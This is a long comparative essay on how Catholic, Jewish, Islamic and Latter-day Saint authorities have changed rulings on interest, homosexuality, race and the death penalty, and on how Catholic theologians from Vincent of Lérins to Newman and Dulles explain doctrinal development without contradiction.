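France forbade interest on loans until a decree of October 1789. Catholics then lent at the legal rate, and their confessors disagreed about whether to absolve them. In 1830 the bishop of Rennes asked Rome for guidance, and Pius VIII answered that the people concerned were not to be disturbed. Further replies in the 1830s extended this to other cases, usually on condition that the lenders were ready to obey any later decision of the Holy See.

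These replies gave priests a rule for the confessional but did not change the theory. No one in Rome explained why the lenders were innocent, and the decision they had promised to obey never came. The French priest Morel admitted in *La question economique* that Catholics now treated loans very differently than their ancestors had. He described the archbishop of Turin's collection of the replies, in which the questions from France and Italy show how anxious the old practice still made people.

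Rome also restated the old doctrine in 1836, when the Holy Office, the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, extended Benedict's letter from Italy to the whole church. A priest that year could read both that lending at interest was a sin in itself and that he should not trouble people who did it. The two instructions are compatible if every such lender had an extrinsic title, but nobody had said that they all did. Kaveny (1999), in *A Response to John T. Noonan, Jr*, compares five changes in Catholic moral teaching, including those on slavery and religious liberty, and finds the change on usury the hardest to reconcile with what the church had officially taught.

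Canon 1543 of the church's first complete code of law, issued in 1917, barred lenders from taking profit by reason of the loan contract itself. Under the same canon, it was "not in itself unlawful" to agree on interest at the rate civil law allowed, unless that rate was clearly excessive (translation given in Ludwig-Wang's *Usury and the Morality of Simple Interest*). A lender could ask for more than the legal rate if he had a proportionate reason. Ordinary lenders no longer had to identify a loss or a missed profit to justify charging interest. The present code, issued in 1983, drops the rule and requires those who manage church property to pay the interest on their loans on time.

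### Why did the ban shrink?

John Noonan, an American lawyer and historian, gave the standard account in his 1957 book *The Scholastic Analysis of Usury*. According to Kaveny's *Listening for the Future in the Voices of the Past* (1994), he showed how generations of theologians and canon lawyers limited the ban and finally abandoned it, and he gave much of the credit to Catholics in commerce and banking. Moralists became more willing to learn from their experience. The Jesuits Vismara describes fit this account, as Lessius listened to the merchants of Antwerp. Carlo Borromeo, the strict archbishop of Milan, also had his vicar question men skilled in finance before he issued instructions to confessors.

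Noonan explains very well why each exception took the form it did. He explains the timing less well, and Kaveny notes that his book has little detail on economic conditions. Merchants had been complaining since the twelfth century, so their experience alone can't explain why Rome left lenders alone in 1830 but not in 1430.

In a more cynical account from 1989, the economists Robert Ekelund, Robert Hébert and Robert Tollison treated the medieval church as a monopoly that used its doctrine to seek rents, meaning income from controlling a market rather than from producing anything. The church was a large borrower, and a ban helped keep down the rates it paid. It could also enforce the ban selectively to favour the bankers who handled papal money. In 2010 Mark Koyama similarly argued that the ban worked as a barrier to entry. Large merchant banks knew how to disguise interest, for instance in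 currency exchange, but small lenders did not. The banks therefore gained from the ban, as did the rulers who taxed or borrowed from them.

Either version helps explain why the penalties fell on pawnbrokers more than on great bankers, and why a ban that so many people evaded lasted so long. The Fuggers' support for Eck also shows that money could influence the theology. But the church's later decisions don't fit its financial interests well. From 1526 the popes raised large sums by selling shares in their government's debt, which paid buyers a regular return, so they had good reason to want investors not to worry that such returns were sinful. Innocent XI and Benedict XIV nevertheless upheld the strict principle. A fair test would compare how strictly the church enforced the ban with how much it was borrowing and lending at the time. Examples alone can't settle the question, because almost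 any decision benefited some part of so large an institution.

In a 2011 article and his 2017 book *Rulers, Religion, and Riches*, the economic historian Jared Rubin argues that a ruler who relies on the clergy for legitimacy has more to lose by breaking their rules. A ruler who relies on them less can permit interest when it suits him. People then lend at interest openly, and religious leaders lose influence if they keep condemning a common practice. Rubin uses this argument mainly to explain why interest restrictions lasted longer in the Islamic world than in Western Europe.

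The best evidence for distinguishing these accounts comes from cases where the state had allowed interest and the church had to respond. At Vienne, the bishops threatened to excommunicate officials of towns that had legalised usury. Five centuries later, the French state had also legalised it, and Rome told confessors to leave the lenders alone. By then the theological arguments for leniency had improved, but the state was also better able to ignore the church. Rowan Dorin's 2023 history *No Return* supports the medieval half of this comparison. It describes how rulers such as Louis IX of France expelled foreign Christian moneylenders at a time when a king could gain the church's favour by acting against usury.

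Germany allowed 5% interest in the sixteenth century, but France waited until 1789, even though merchants in Lyon knew as much about credit as those in Antwerp or Augsburg and French theologians could read Lessius. If merchants' experience had been the main cause, the French clergy should have moved earlier. This supports Rubin, though France also had unusually strict moralists, whose influence may have kept the law in place. The title of civil law and canon 1543 also support him, since in both cases theologians or church lawyers made the state's decision part of their own rule.

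Rubin's account has more trouble explaining the steps of the fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries, because popes approved annuities and pawn banks while they still had great influence over rulers. But Leo X says that city magistrates had founded many of the pawn banks, so governments may have led there as well. Rubin's account seems best at explaining when the church gave way, and Noonan's at explaining how.

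Quebec comes close to a clean test of Rubin's account because its laws came from a British government that did not depend on Catholic priests for legitimacy. In *Prêtres et prêteurs au XIXe siècle*, Hudon finds that laws of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries let private people lend at interest, against church law, and that the clergy debated the matter repeatedly until about 1868 as they tried to adapt their pastoral practice. The law changed first and the clergy adapted afterward, as Rubin would expect. But Hudon says the clergy were adapting to new economic realities as well as new laws. Both arrived together in the growing colony, so their effects are hard to separate.

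## How do Jewish and Islamic jurists change a ruling without a central authority?

Jewish and Muslim jurists change a ruling by publishing opinions that others then follow or ignore, so jurists may still dispute a change long after ordinary people have come to rely on it. Both traditions forbid lending at interest, as the medieval Catholic Church did, and some jurists in each have found ways for believers to earn a fixed return.

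### Hillel and the sabbatical year

Deuteronomy tells Israelites to cancel each other's debts every seventh year, and not to refuse a poor neighbour a loan because that year is close. Lenders did refuse, and Hillel, a sage of the first century BCE, responded with a document called the prosbul. In the wording given in *Gittin 36*, a page of the Babylonian Talmud, the creditor hands his bonds over to named judges so that he can recover the money "at any time I shall desire". The seventh year cancelled only private debts, so a creditor who had transferred his loan to a court could still collect it. According to a note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sheviit*, debts were already exempt from cancellation if the creditor delivered the bonds to a court, and Hillel let him make a declaration instead.

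The rabbis of the Talmud asked how Hillel could keep a debt in force when the Torah cancels it. Abaye, a fourth-century rabbi, answered that the Torah no longer cancelled debts in Hillel's time. The verse on the release mentions it twice, which an earlier authority had taken to mean that a release of land and a release of money must operate together. The release of land had lapsed, so the release of money had too. Rabbis before Hillel had kept cancelling debts as a reminder, so in Abaye's view Hillel was making an exception to a rabbinic rule rather than to the Torah.

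If Abaye was right, those earlier rabbis had deprived lenders of money the Torah let them collect. Abaye replied that rabbis may tell people to refrain from something the Torah requires, in this case repaying. His contemporary Rava said that a court has the power to take property from its owner, and cited the book of Ezra, where leaders threaten to confiscate the goods of anyone who misses an assembly. Rava's answer is bolder, because a court with that power could presumably take the money back from the debtor too, and Hillel would not need a theory about land.

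Posen Library's *Bavli Gittin* describes Abaye's account as revisionist. Older sources from Palestine present Hillel as overriding a law of the Torah, while the later Babylonian rabbis presented his innovation as a return to the Torah's position. Maimonides followed them in the twelfth century. In a passage available on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, he writes that a prosbul works only when the cancellation of debts is a rabbinic rule, not when the Torah itself requires it.

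Hillel's prosbul let lenders collect debts that the sabbatical year would otherwise cancel. Samuel, a third-century rabbi, called it a presumption by judges and said he would abolish it if he could. The Talmud's editors object that a court cannot annul another court's decision unless it is greater in wisdom and in numbers, and conclude that Samuel meant "if I am ever greater than Hillel". Another rabbi, Nahman, wanted to treat every loan as if the creditor had already written a prosbul. No vote settled the dispute. Hillel's reputation made the prosbul hard to attack, and lenders had good reason to keep using it.

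### A loan that is officially an investment

The Torah's ban on interest between Jews binds the borrower as well as the lender. The usual way around it is the heter iska, a contract that makes the lender an investor and the borrower his manager. Rabbis in Talmudic times treated money handed to a trader for a share of the profit as half loan and half deposit, so investor and trader shared any loss equally. If $1,000,000 shrinks to $800,000, each loses $100,000. But most lenders want all their money back, plus a fixed return.

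Rosensweig (2026), in *Debt, Equity, and the Tricky Case of the Iska*, explains how rabbis gave investors both protection from loss and a predictable return. In the fifteenth century, Israel Isserlin advised an investor to accept the risk of nearly every loss, but to require the manager to prove any loss through the testimony of the rabbi and the cantor, who would almost certainly know nothing about it. Isserlin worried that this might make the words of the Torah "a mockery and a jest", but recommended it anyway. Later rabbis required the manager either to swear a solemn oath to what he had earned or to pay an agreed rate, such as 4%. Pious Jews avoid even truthful oaths, so he pays the agreed rate. The American rabbi J. David Bleich, in *Contemporary Halakhic Problems*, credits the first standard text to Mendel Avigdors of Cracow in the sixteenth century. Catholic theologians were defending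 a similar arrangement, the triple contract, in the same period.

A recent case at the Beth Din of America, a rabbinical court, shows how the contract works in a dispute. On 1 January 2024 one man gave another $500,000. They signed a promissory note at 4% interest, and also an iska contract which stated that it prevailed over any other agreement. The money went into a brokerage account that lost more than 75% of its value in seven months. The first man said he had made a loan, while the second said he had managed an investment and that the loss fell on the investor.

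The judges agreed that the money was an investment, but ordered the manager to return the full $500,000 with 4% a year. The contract required two qualified witnesses to any loss. The manager offered bank statements and two bank employees to vouch for them, but the judges wanted religiously observant witnesses who had seen the losses happen, and nobody sees an electronic trade in that sense. Rosensweig recognizes the difficulty with this outcome. Rabbis accept the heter iska only because the manager really could prove a loss, and if he never can, the contract looks very much like a loan at interest. But if bank statements were enough, the lender would have little protection.

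Rabbis also disagree about who may use the contract. Moshe Feinstein, one of the most respected American authorities of the twentieth century, allowed it only for business ventures that both sides understood, and wrote that it is "not an incantation or charm". Around 1900, Shalom Schwadron had allowed it for personal loans, reasoning that the borrower could have invested the money and pays to avoid swearing that he did not. Common practice followed Schwadron's view, and Satlow describes the permission widening from partnerships to investment loans and then to consumer loans.

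In *The Prohibition of Ribbit in the Modern World*, Rabbi Daniel Wolf, who teaches at an Israeli yeshiva, is uneasy that people now behave as if there were no ban on interest, even though an overdraft that pays for groceries is hardly a business. He suggests that the heter iska may be an evasion, but a tolerable one, since charging interest in a modern economy is no longer a moral failing. This is more candid than the standard defence, and in saying it Wolf concedes that the moral judgement changed and the legal form followed. Similarly, Gamoran (2008) argues in *Jewish Law in Transition* that rabbis relaxed the ban over the centuries because it was hurting the Jewish economy.

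### Three rulings in one day

Conservative Judaism, a mainly American movement that treats Jewish law as binding but open to development, has something closer to a legislature. Its Committee on Jewish Law and Standards has 25 voting members, and a paper needs only six votes to become an official opinion. But a notice on the committee's papers describes the individual rabbi as the authority on interpreting and applying the law.

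On 6 December 2006 the committee approved three papers on homosexuality that reached conflicting conclusions. *Homosexuality, Human Dignity & Halakhah* (Dorff, Nevins and Reisner 2006) opened the way to gay rabbis and same-sex ceremonies. Roth (2006) upheld the existing ban on both. *Same-Sex Attraction and Halakhah* (Levy 2006) also upheld the ban and, as JTA reported, called for therapy to change gay people's orientation.

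The permissive paper depends on the distinction between biblical and rabbinic prohibitions, which Abaye would have recognised. It reads Leviticus as forbidding only anal sex between men. Jewish law had always forbidden other intimacy too, but medieval authorities disagreed about whether that ban came from the Torah, as Maimonides thought, or from the rabbis, as Nahmanides thought. The paper sides with Nahmanides and argues that a lifetime without any permitted relationship violates human dignity, which can override a rabbinic rule. It leaves the biblical ban in place. It also rejects a more radical paper's claim that Leviticus forbids only relationships that could never become marriages, because no ancient or modern commentator supported that reading.

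The permissive paper passed by 13 votes to 12. Roth's passed by 13 to 8 with four abstentions, and Levy's passed with six in favour, eight against and 11 abstaining. Adam Kligfeld voted for both the permissive paper and Roth's, and Aaron Mackler voted for both the permissive paper and Levy's. Their votes are consistent if a vote certifies that an opinion is a legitimate reading of the law, whether or not the voter would follow it himself. JTA reported that two papers removing all barriers received seven votes, one more than Levy's, but failed because the committee had classed them as legislation, which needs an absolute majority. A rabbi who wants a change therefore has a strong incentive to present it as interpretation.

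Under this system each rabbi chose which opinion to follow, and the permissive one spread. Nevins writes in *LGBT Life and Halakhah* that this led the movement's American seminaries, and eventually its Israeli one, to admit openly gay students. An official of the Israeli seminary had said in 2006 that the decision would not bind his movement, so the seminary was free to refuse. In 2012 the committee approved ceremonies for same-sex marriage. Nevins has since apologised for a passage that told bisexual people to marry someone of the opposite sex.

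### Ijtihad, maslaha and darura

Muslim jurists can reach a new ruling in several recognised ways, including ijtihad, a jurist's own reasoning where the Qur'an and the Sunnah (the Prophet Muhammad's example) do not settle a question directly. Al-Shafi'i, who founded one of the main Sunni schools of law, confined ijtihad to analogy with cases the texts do settle. Ijtihad does not apply where a text is certain in both origin and meaning, so a reformer usually has to show that the text does not cover the new case.

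Under maslaha, or public benefit, a jurist may permit a useful practice that scripture neither allows nor forbids. Darura, or necessity, is more limited. A jurist who uses it accepts that an act is forbidden but excuses it because people cannot manage without it. Ebusuud Efendi, the mufti of Istanbul from 1545 to 1574, used this argument to defend interest charged by pious foundations. According to El-Gamal (2003), in *"Interest" and the Paradox of Contemporary Islamic Law and Finance*, the Ottoman sultan approved, but most scholars in the Arab world rejected the ruling. Because Ebusuud's argument left the ban on interest in place, they could reject it by denying that the need was real.

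### Is bank interest riba?

The Qur'an severely condemns riba, translated as "usury" or "interest", but jurists disagree about whether it includes the interest a modern bank pays. Sailan Muslim's *Fatwas on Islamic Banking and Finance* records that in 1907 the mufti of Egypt, Bakri al-Sadafi, ruled that a fixed-rate business loan from a bank was riba. In 1906 the reformist journal *al-Manar* had argued that a known profit on invested money differs from the riba that ruins households.

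Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi brought that argument into official rulings. According to an Arabic rebuttal by the scholar Alaa al-Din Zaatari, Tantawi issued a statement on 8 September 1989, as mufti of Egypt, that bank transactions are neither all forbidden nor all lawful. By 2002 he headed al-Azhar, the Cairo mosque and university that many Sunni Muslims regard as their leading centre of learning. That October the chairman of a Cairo bank asked him whether it could pay customers a profit fixed in advance. The chairman enclosed a sample document for an account of 100,000 Egyptian pounds that would earn 10,000 over the year.

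Tantawi passed the question to al-Azhar's Islamic Research Academy, which approved the practice within ten days. He signed the full fatwa on 2 December. The English text, *Al Azhar University fatwa allows for fixed returns on Bank deposits* (2014), treats the customer as an investor and the bank as his agent. Tantawi argues that no text in the Qur'an or the Sunnah forbids the two sides from fixing the profit, and that the Qur'an permits trade by mutual consent. He places the matter among the benefits on which scripture is silent, not with creed and worship, which cannot change. He adds that fixed returns let customers plan their lives and give managers a reason to earn more than they promised, and that the courts can deal with cases where the bank makes an overall loss.

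The obstacle was the classical rule for a mudaraba, a partnership in which one side supplies the money and the other the work. Under this rule, the investor may claim a share of the profits, perhaps 30%, but not a percentage of his capital. Tantawi replied that no scripture supports the rule, and that in a dishonest age a manager could hide his profits, so the investor needed the protection of a fixed sum. The rabbis who drafted the heter iska had the same worry about hidden profits.

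In January 2003 the fiqh academy of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, a body of jurists whom its member states appoint, met in Doha and rejected the fatwa. ("Fiqh" means Islamic jurisprudence.) Its members made four main arguments:

- Conventional banks may not trade or invest freely as the fatwa assumes, and mostly make loans at interest.
- A depositor is a lender, since the bank guarantees his money whatever happens.
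- Jurists agree that all bank interest is riba.
- Even in a genuine partnership the investor must take a share of actual profits, because risk is what justifies his return.

El-Gamal, an economist, finds the first argument clearly valid. Tantawi condemned interest-bearing loans but never asked what the bank did with the depositor's money. His opponents are open to a similar objection. In a common form of Islamic finance, the bank buys the car a customer wants and sells it to him at once for a higher price, payable over time. The mark-up follows market interest rates. In 1999 an American banking regulator allowed banks to offer such deals because it found them functionally equivalent to secured lending. Muhammad Taqi Usmani, a Pakistani jurist who has sat on the religious boards of several Islamic banks, calls the method a "border-line transaction" and hopes that partnerships will replace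 it.

So both camps accept a fixed return but disagree about which contract makes it lawful. El-Gamal suggests combining their positions, so that Islamic banks, which already hold assets the jurists approve, could also promise depositors a fixed profit. His proposal is the most coherent of the three, though it would require each side to accept the part of the other's reasoning it likes least.

### What counts as success

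Tantawi's ruling did not end the dispute in Egypt. In January 2015 the Salafist Call, a conservative religious movement, again declared bank interest forbidden, although Al-Monitor (2015) noted that al-Azhar, its research academy and the state's fatwa office all officially held otherwise. A few months earlier, Egyptians had queued at banks to buy government certificates that financed the Suez Canal project and paid 12%. Such widespread use is the closest thing to a verdict on the ruling, but it does not by itself show that people accepted the ruling as legitimate. Some buyers accepted the fatwa, others had probably never thought about it, and some may have believed they were sinning.

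A ruling can spread widely because of the scholar's reputation. Utami, in *Banking Interest in the Contemporary Jurist's Perspective*, reports that many Muslim economists follow the opinions of Yusuf al-Qaradawi, an Egyptian-born jurist based in Qatar, and that some banks and insurers made them company policy. El-Gamal writes that satellite television and the internet greatly increased the influence of such popular jurists.

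State backing makes a ruling usable, but it can make the jurist look less independent. Tantawi's academy certified Egypt's new property finance law as compliant with Islamic law in 2001, according to a document from the Financial Regulatory Authority Egypt. El-Gamal notes that both of Tantawi's opinions appeared when the government worried that Egyptians were saving too little. Private money can also compromise a jurist. Hegazy (2019), in *Fatwas and the Fate of Islamic Finance*, points out that a large majority of fatwas on Islamic finance come from scholars who hold a job or advisory post at the institutions concerned.

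Foreign customers can also limit what regulators permit. Malaysian regulators allowed trading in debt, which most Arab and Pakistani jurists reject, but later moved towards the stricter view because they wanted to sell Malaysian bonds to investors who followed those jurists.

### Who counts as an insider

Usmani (2002) answered the Egyptian academy on an Islamic question-and-answer site two days before Tantawi signed the fatwa. He wrote that the academy had "no outstanding scholars in it" at present, and that the opinions of "some unknown persons" could not overturn the community's position. He also argued that evidence from scripture matters more than any scholar's opinion, but he still used his opponents' standing as a reason to discount them. Tantawi's supporters could point to his office, which Usmani did not regard as proof of learning. A Pakistani court had earlier dismissed the 1989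 ruling as Tantawi's solitary opinion, and Zaatari says that five members of the academy resigned over the later one.

The Conservative movement went through something similar. Roth, whose own paper had just passed, resigned from the law committee with Levy and two others. He said the reasoning of the permissive paper was "outside the pale" of acceptable legal argument. But he stayed in the movement and kept his post at its New York seminary, so he rejected the paper as Jewish law while still accepting the rabbis who wrote it as colleagues. Agudath Israel, a strictly Orthodox organisation, went further. It did not regard the committee as insiders at all, and called the decision an "abandonment of pretense of fealty to Judaism".

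Catholics can ask Rome who speaks for the church, but a Muslim has to choose a scholar, and that choice may largely decide the answer. On 1 October 2002 a woman wrote to a religious website about her family's income, which came entirely from interest on her husband's Egyptian investment certificates (IslamWeb's *Controversy regarding investment cards* (2002)). The site had told her that the interest was forbidden, while Tantawi and another al-Azhar scholar had said that it was lawful. She and her children had decided not to touch the money until they knew whether it was lawful, but her husband was still using it to buy their food.

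## How do churches explain that a changed teaching is not a contradiction?

A rabbi or mufti who rejects an old ruling can say that other scholars were mistaken. A pope who rejects an old teaching has a harder task, because the popes and councils that taught it had the same authority he is using to change it. If they were wrong, Catholics may ask why he should be right. Catholic theologians have therefore worked hard to explain how a teaching can change without contradicting itself. Latter-day Saints need such explanations less because they believe in continuing revelation, though that belief brings its own difficulties.

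### Growth and alteration

The oldest explanation that Catholics still use comes from Vincent of Lérins, a fifth-century monk on an island off southern France. He wrote that the church could make a great deal of progress, even though his best-known rule, that Christians should hold what everyone has believed, always and everywhere, seems to forbid any change.

Vincent of Lérins distinguished progress, in which "each thing is enlarged within itself", from alteration, in which "one thing is transformed into something else" (translated in Guarino, 2006, *Tradition and Doctrinal Development*). A child grows into an adult and a seed into a plant without becoming a different thing. Vincent thought that the church's understanding could grow in the same way, provided that it kept to the same doctrine, meaning and judgement.

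Popes have quoted Vincent both to support change and to resist it. According to Guarino, Pius IX quoted him in 1854 when defining a new dogma, that Mary was conceived without original sin, and Pius X quoted him in the 1910 oath that made clergy reject the idea that dogmas change their meaning. Vincent's images of growth make development look easier to distinguish from contradiction than it is. A gardener knows that an acorn becomes an oak because she has seen other acorns do so. Nobody has seen another Catholic Church develop, so its mature form can't be recognised in advance.

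### Newman's seven notes

John Henry Newman tried to make the distinction more exact. In 1845 he was an Anglican deciding whether to become a Catholic, and the usual Anglican objection was that Rome had corrupted the original faith with its teachings on Mary and the saints. He needed a way to tell growth from corruption. In six months he wrote a book that offered seven "tests", which he later called "notes", and some of them are more satisfactory than others, according to the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales in *Development of Doctrine*. He defines them in the chapter *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions*:

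- Preservation of type: the teaching keeps its basic character, as a young bird does not grow into a fish.
- Continuity of principles: the principles behind the teaching stay in force.
- Power of assimilation: the teaching can absorb outside ideas and make them its own.
- Logical sequence: people can see afterwards that the later form follows from the earlier one.
- Anticipation of its future: hints of the later form appear early.
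- Conservative action upon its past: the later form protects what came before and does not reverse it.
- Chronic vigour: the teaching stays alive for a long time, whereas corruption is brief or lifeless.

The table applies these notes to the three changes. Newman was writing about Catholic doctrine and did not have Latter-day Saints in mind.

| Note | Ending the restriction | Rejecting the deicide charge | Permitting interest |
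|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation of type | Passes: the priesthood remained a lay office for men | Passes: Christ's death for sinners remained central | Doubtful: a ban on any charge became a ban on excessive ones |
| Continuity of principles | Passes: leaders still looked to revelation | Passes: the bishops argued from scripture | Passes until 1983, when the rule left church law |
| Power of assimilation | Unclear: leaders never credited outside research | Passes: the church took up a Jewish historian's criticism | Passes: theologians learned from merchants |
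| Logical sequence | Mixed: it fits the belief that people answer only for their own sins, but not the curse of Cain | Passes if the starting point is Romans 11 | Passes step by step, as each exception led to the next |
| Anticipation of its future | Passes: Elijah Abel held the priesthood in 1836 | Passes: Romans, and the catechism of Trent | Passes: Aquinas allowed compensation for a loss |
| Conservative action upon its past | Mixed: it ended a "direct commandment", though leaders had said it would end | Fails against centuries of preaching, passes against Paul | Doubtful: the rule survived but covered almost nothing |
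| Chronic vigour | Too early to say after 48 years | Promising after 61 years | Passes: Rome has left lenders alone since the 1830s |

All three changes do fairly well on Newman's notes, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the notes to tell genuine developments from corruptions. Many of the passes depend on which earlier teaching one compares the change with. Newman writes that developments which merely "contradict and reverse" earlier doctrine "are certainly corrupt". But the bishops of 1965 reversed John Chrysostom and agreed with Paul, and Newman's notes do not settle which of the two should count.

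Newman thought that corruptions soon die out, so his test of "chronic vigour" would have favoured the old teachings. In 1900, for example, the charge that Jews were guilty of deicide had lasted more than fifteen centuries. Newman also allowed a true development to look very different from its origin, as a butterfly does from a grub, so it is hard to say what change would clearly fail his tests.

Newman's notes measure how faithfully a teaching develops an original idea, but a faithful development can still be false. He argued that Lutheranism's slide into what he called infidelity was a faithful development of Luther's starting point.

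### Fixed principles, changing applications

Benedict XVI gave a simpler account in his Christmas speech to Vatican officials, *Address of His Holiness Benedict XVI to the Roman Curia* (2005). He said some Catholics saw the Second Vatican Council as a break with the past and wanted to follow its spirit beyond what its documents said. Benedict objected that bishops are stewards, and that nobody had authorised them to write the church a new constitution. He preferred to read the council as reform, in which the church grows but remains the same church.

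Pope Benedict XVI acknowledged that the Second Vatican Council had changed things. He argued that a church decision about a particular situation combines a lasting principle with a judgement about the circumstances. If the circumstances change, the church can revise the judgement and keep the principle.

Benedict's main example was religious freedom. The church could not accept it as a way of saying that nobody can know the truth about God, but the council had accepted it because people can come to the truth only by conviction and no state can impose it on them. He added that the early martyrs had died for freedom of conscience, so the council had recovered something older than the policy it gave up. He acknowledged that the council had "reviewed or even corrected certain historical decisions".

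This account fits usury quite well. Theologians could say that charging for nothing was always wrong, but that lenders came to lose something real by lending as the chances to invest increased. It doesn't fit the deicide charge, although Benedict lists the church's relationship with the faith of Israel among the questions the council had to settle. Whether first-century Jews were collectively guilty is a question about the past, so nothing that happened between 1215 and 1965 could change the answer. The older preachers were wrong about this from the start, and had not simply applied a sound principle to circumstances that later changed.

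In a 1996 reply to John Noonan in the journal *Faith & Reason*, Patrick O'Neil makes a distinction that comes closer to covering that case. He observes that some church judgements rest on a factual premise, which the church can get wrong. When Leo XIII declared Anglican ordinations void, for example, his view of what makes an ordination valid was a matter of faith, but his view of what Anglicans had done was ordinary history. A Catholic could likewise say that the deicide charge rested on a factual mistake, and keep the principle that people are responsible for a killing they knowingly take part in. But O'Neil makes an exception for facts that scripture attests, and preachers had believed that this one came straight from the Gospels. The defence therefore works only if one also admits that the church had long misread them.

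### Did the church reverse itself?

Noonan, the historian of usury, thought the church had reversed some of its teachings. In his summary, which O'Neil quotes, lending at interest went from forbidden to lawful, slavery from permissible to unlawful, and the persecution of heretics from required to forbidden. In her review of his 2005 book *A Church That Can And Cannot Change*, Swaner says he concludes that the church now sees its former teaching on all three as erroneous.

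Noonan's evidence is strongest on slavery and heresy. In *Experience and the Development of Moral Doctrine* (1999), he notes that Alphonsus Liguori, whose eighteenth-century manual became a standard work, addressed slavery in a single question, under the commandment against stealing, about whether slaves captured in a just war could lawfully run away. In 1866 the Holy Office ruled that buying and selling slaves was not contrary to natural law, but in 1993 John Paul II listed slavery among acts that are always wrong.

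Aquinas defended handing relapsed heretics to the state for execution. In 1940 John Ryan, an American priest known for his liberal politics, still taught that an ideal Catholic state had a duty to suppress heresy. Eight years later the Jesuit John Courtney Murray argued that the church's principles did not require this, and his superiors eventually forbade him to write on the subject. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council voted 2,308 to 70 to declare religious freedom a human right.

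Noonan thought experience had caused these changes. The bishops who voted for religious freedom had lived under totalitarian governments or had seen the Catholic Church flourish in the United States. But he did not think experience decides anything by itself, because the church has to judge whose experience counts.

The Jesuit cardinal Avery Dulles answered him in *First Things*. In *Development or Reversal?*, Dulles separates revealed truths from social teaching, in which principles stay constant and rules have to fit a changing society. He denies that there was a reversal in any of Noonan's cases:

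- On slavery, he says that popes condemned the enslavement of conquered peoples from 1435, but that none ever condemned slavery in every form. Noonan had quoted John Paul II confessing a "sin of man against man" at a slave house in Senegal, and Dulles points out that the pope was speaking of the slave trade, which earlier popes had also condemned.
- On usury, he says that moralists limited the ban when lenders began to finance industry and commerce, which he calls a "nuancing" of the teaching. The church still condemns exorbitant interest.
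- On religious freedom, he says that nineteenth-century popes were condemning governments that seized church schools and suppressed religious orders, and did not have the American system in mind.

Dulles is right about the speech in Senegal, and he makes a fair case that nineteenth-century popes faced something quite different from American liberty. He is less convincing on coercion and usury. He says that the principle against coercing consciences stayed constant, yet Leo X condemned Luther's statement that burning heretics is against the will of the Spirit. Benedict XIV taught in 1745 that even a small charge for the loan itself was a sin, so Dulles can defend continuity on usury only by letting the word change its meaning.

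Dulles has to explain why John Paul II called slavery "intrinsically evil" in an encyclical that defined such acts as wrong without exception. He replies that the encyclical's list of such acts also included deportation and degrading working conditions, which cannot always be avoided, and that the pope would probably have accepted some qualifications if pressed. That may be true, but it defends continuity by weakening the church's condemnation of slavery, which many Catholics would find worse than admitting a reversal.

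Noonan's former law clerk Cathleen Kaveny thought the two sides were talking past each other. In *A Response to John T. Noonan, Jr*, she separates changes in the acts the church permits from changes in its reasoning and in its official statements. On her reading, the reasoning on usury changed rather little. The church had taught that lending at interest is always wrong, and came to hold that it is always wrong "in precapitalist cultures". The norm still has no exceptions, but it no longer applies to the economies most Catholics live in. The teaching on slavery changed in the opposite direction, from treating it as wrong depending on the culture to treating it as wrong everywhere.

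The pre-capitalist reading of the usury ban is neater than saying that the church was wrong, but it is difficult to find anyone who taught it at the time. Aquinas argued from what money is, and his argument does not depend on the kind of economy. Innocent XI and Benedict XIV upheld the ban when Antwerp and Amsterdam had long been full of investors. O'Neil blames the old ban on poor economics and now counts interest as fair payment for the time value of money, but Innocent XI condemned very nearly that argument in 1679. The pre-capitalist reading is best understood as a proposal for how the church should now interpret its old teaching.

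### A new revelation in place of continuity

In 1978, Latter-day Saint leaders did not have to show that the new rule grew out of the old one. The apostle Bruce McConkie explained why on 18 August, ten weeks after the announcement, in a talk to nearly a thousand of the church's religion teachers. In an account published by Mormonr, a website on Latter-day Saint history, he recalled that he was about to speak on another subject when the organiser asked him for guidance on the revelation.

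*All Are Alike unto God* (McConkie, 1978) begins with a Book of Mormon verse in which God denies nobody who comes to him, "black and white, bond and free". McConkie said the verse had taken on a new meaning. As a precedent, he said that God had once restricted the gospel almost entirely to the people of Israel and later sent the apostles to everyone else. In the same way, he said, there was now "a new day and a new arrangement", and it no longer made any difference what anyone had said about Black people before 1 June 1978.

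Newman uses the same turning point in the New Testament to argue nearly the opposite. In the book of Acts, Peter has a vision in which a voice tells him to eat animals that Jewish law forbids, and he concludes that he may preach to non-Jews. Newman grants that this must have shocked Peter, but says the command was already implied in the faith he held. McConkie says instead that God had given a new instruction and the old one no longer applied. Newman rejects that idea. As an example of what does not count as development, he gives the Muslim doctrine that later verses of the Qur'an can cancel earlier ones. He took the example from a hostile English biography of Muhammad.

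McConkie's approach is more candid than most of the Catholic theories. He told the teachers that he and earlier leaders had spoken with limited understanding, and he did not try to show that Brigham Young had meant something else. But church president Wilford Woodruff promised in 1890, in a statement the church prints with its scriptures, that God will never let the president lead Latter-day Saints astray.

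Members who accept both statements can reconcile them in two main ways. They can believe, as most of those surveyed in 2016 did, that God wanted the restriction until 1978, but then they have to explain why he would exclude people for their ancestry. Or they can believe that earlier presidents were mistaken and that Woodruff's promise covers only the gravest errors. The current president may then be mistaken too, and members must wait for a later president to identify the mistake.

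Latter-day Saint leaders have mostly dealt with this by giving the living prophet more authority than dead ones. In a 1980 speech, the apostle Ezra Taft Benson said that the living prophet matters more to members than a dead one. This lets a church president's new instructions override earlier teachings, but the next president can override his in the same way.

### The death penalty since 2018

Capital punishment is a current test of the Catholic theories. Aquinas defended it, and Noonan notes that the popes used it as an ordinary part of criminal law in the territory they governed. In 1995 John Paul II taught that society very rarely, if ever, needed execution to defend itself. In August 2018 Pope Francis went further and replaced paragraph 2267 of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic teaching. The new text calls the death penalty "inadmissible because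 it is an attack on the inviolability and dignity of the person", and commits the church to working for its abolition worldwide.

Francis gave three reasons in the paragraph: people increasingly see that even someone guilty of a terrible crime keeps their dignity, there is a new understanding of what state punishment is for, and better prisons can protect the public without depriving the prisoner of the chance to repent.

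Cardinal Luis Ladaria, then head of the Vatican's doctrinal office, gave the official defence of the revision in a letter to the bishops. He called it an authentic development that did not contradict earlier teaching, arguing that earlier popes had lived when it was harder to make sure that a criminal could not offend again. Francis had prepared for the revision in an October 2017 speech that quoted Vincent of Lérins on progress.

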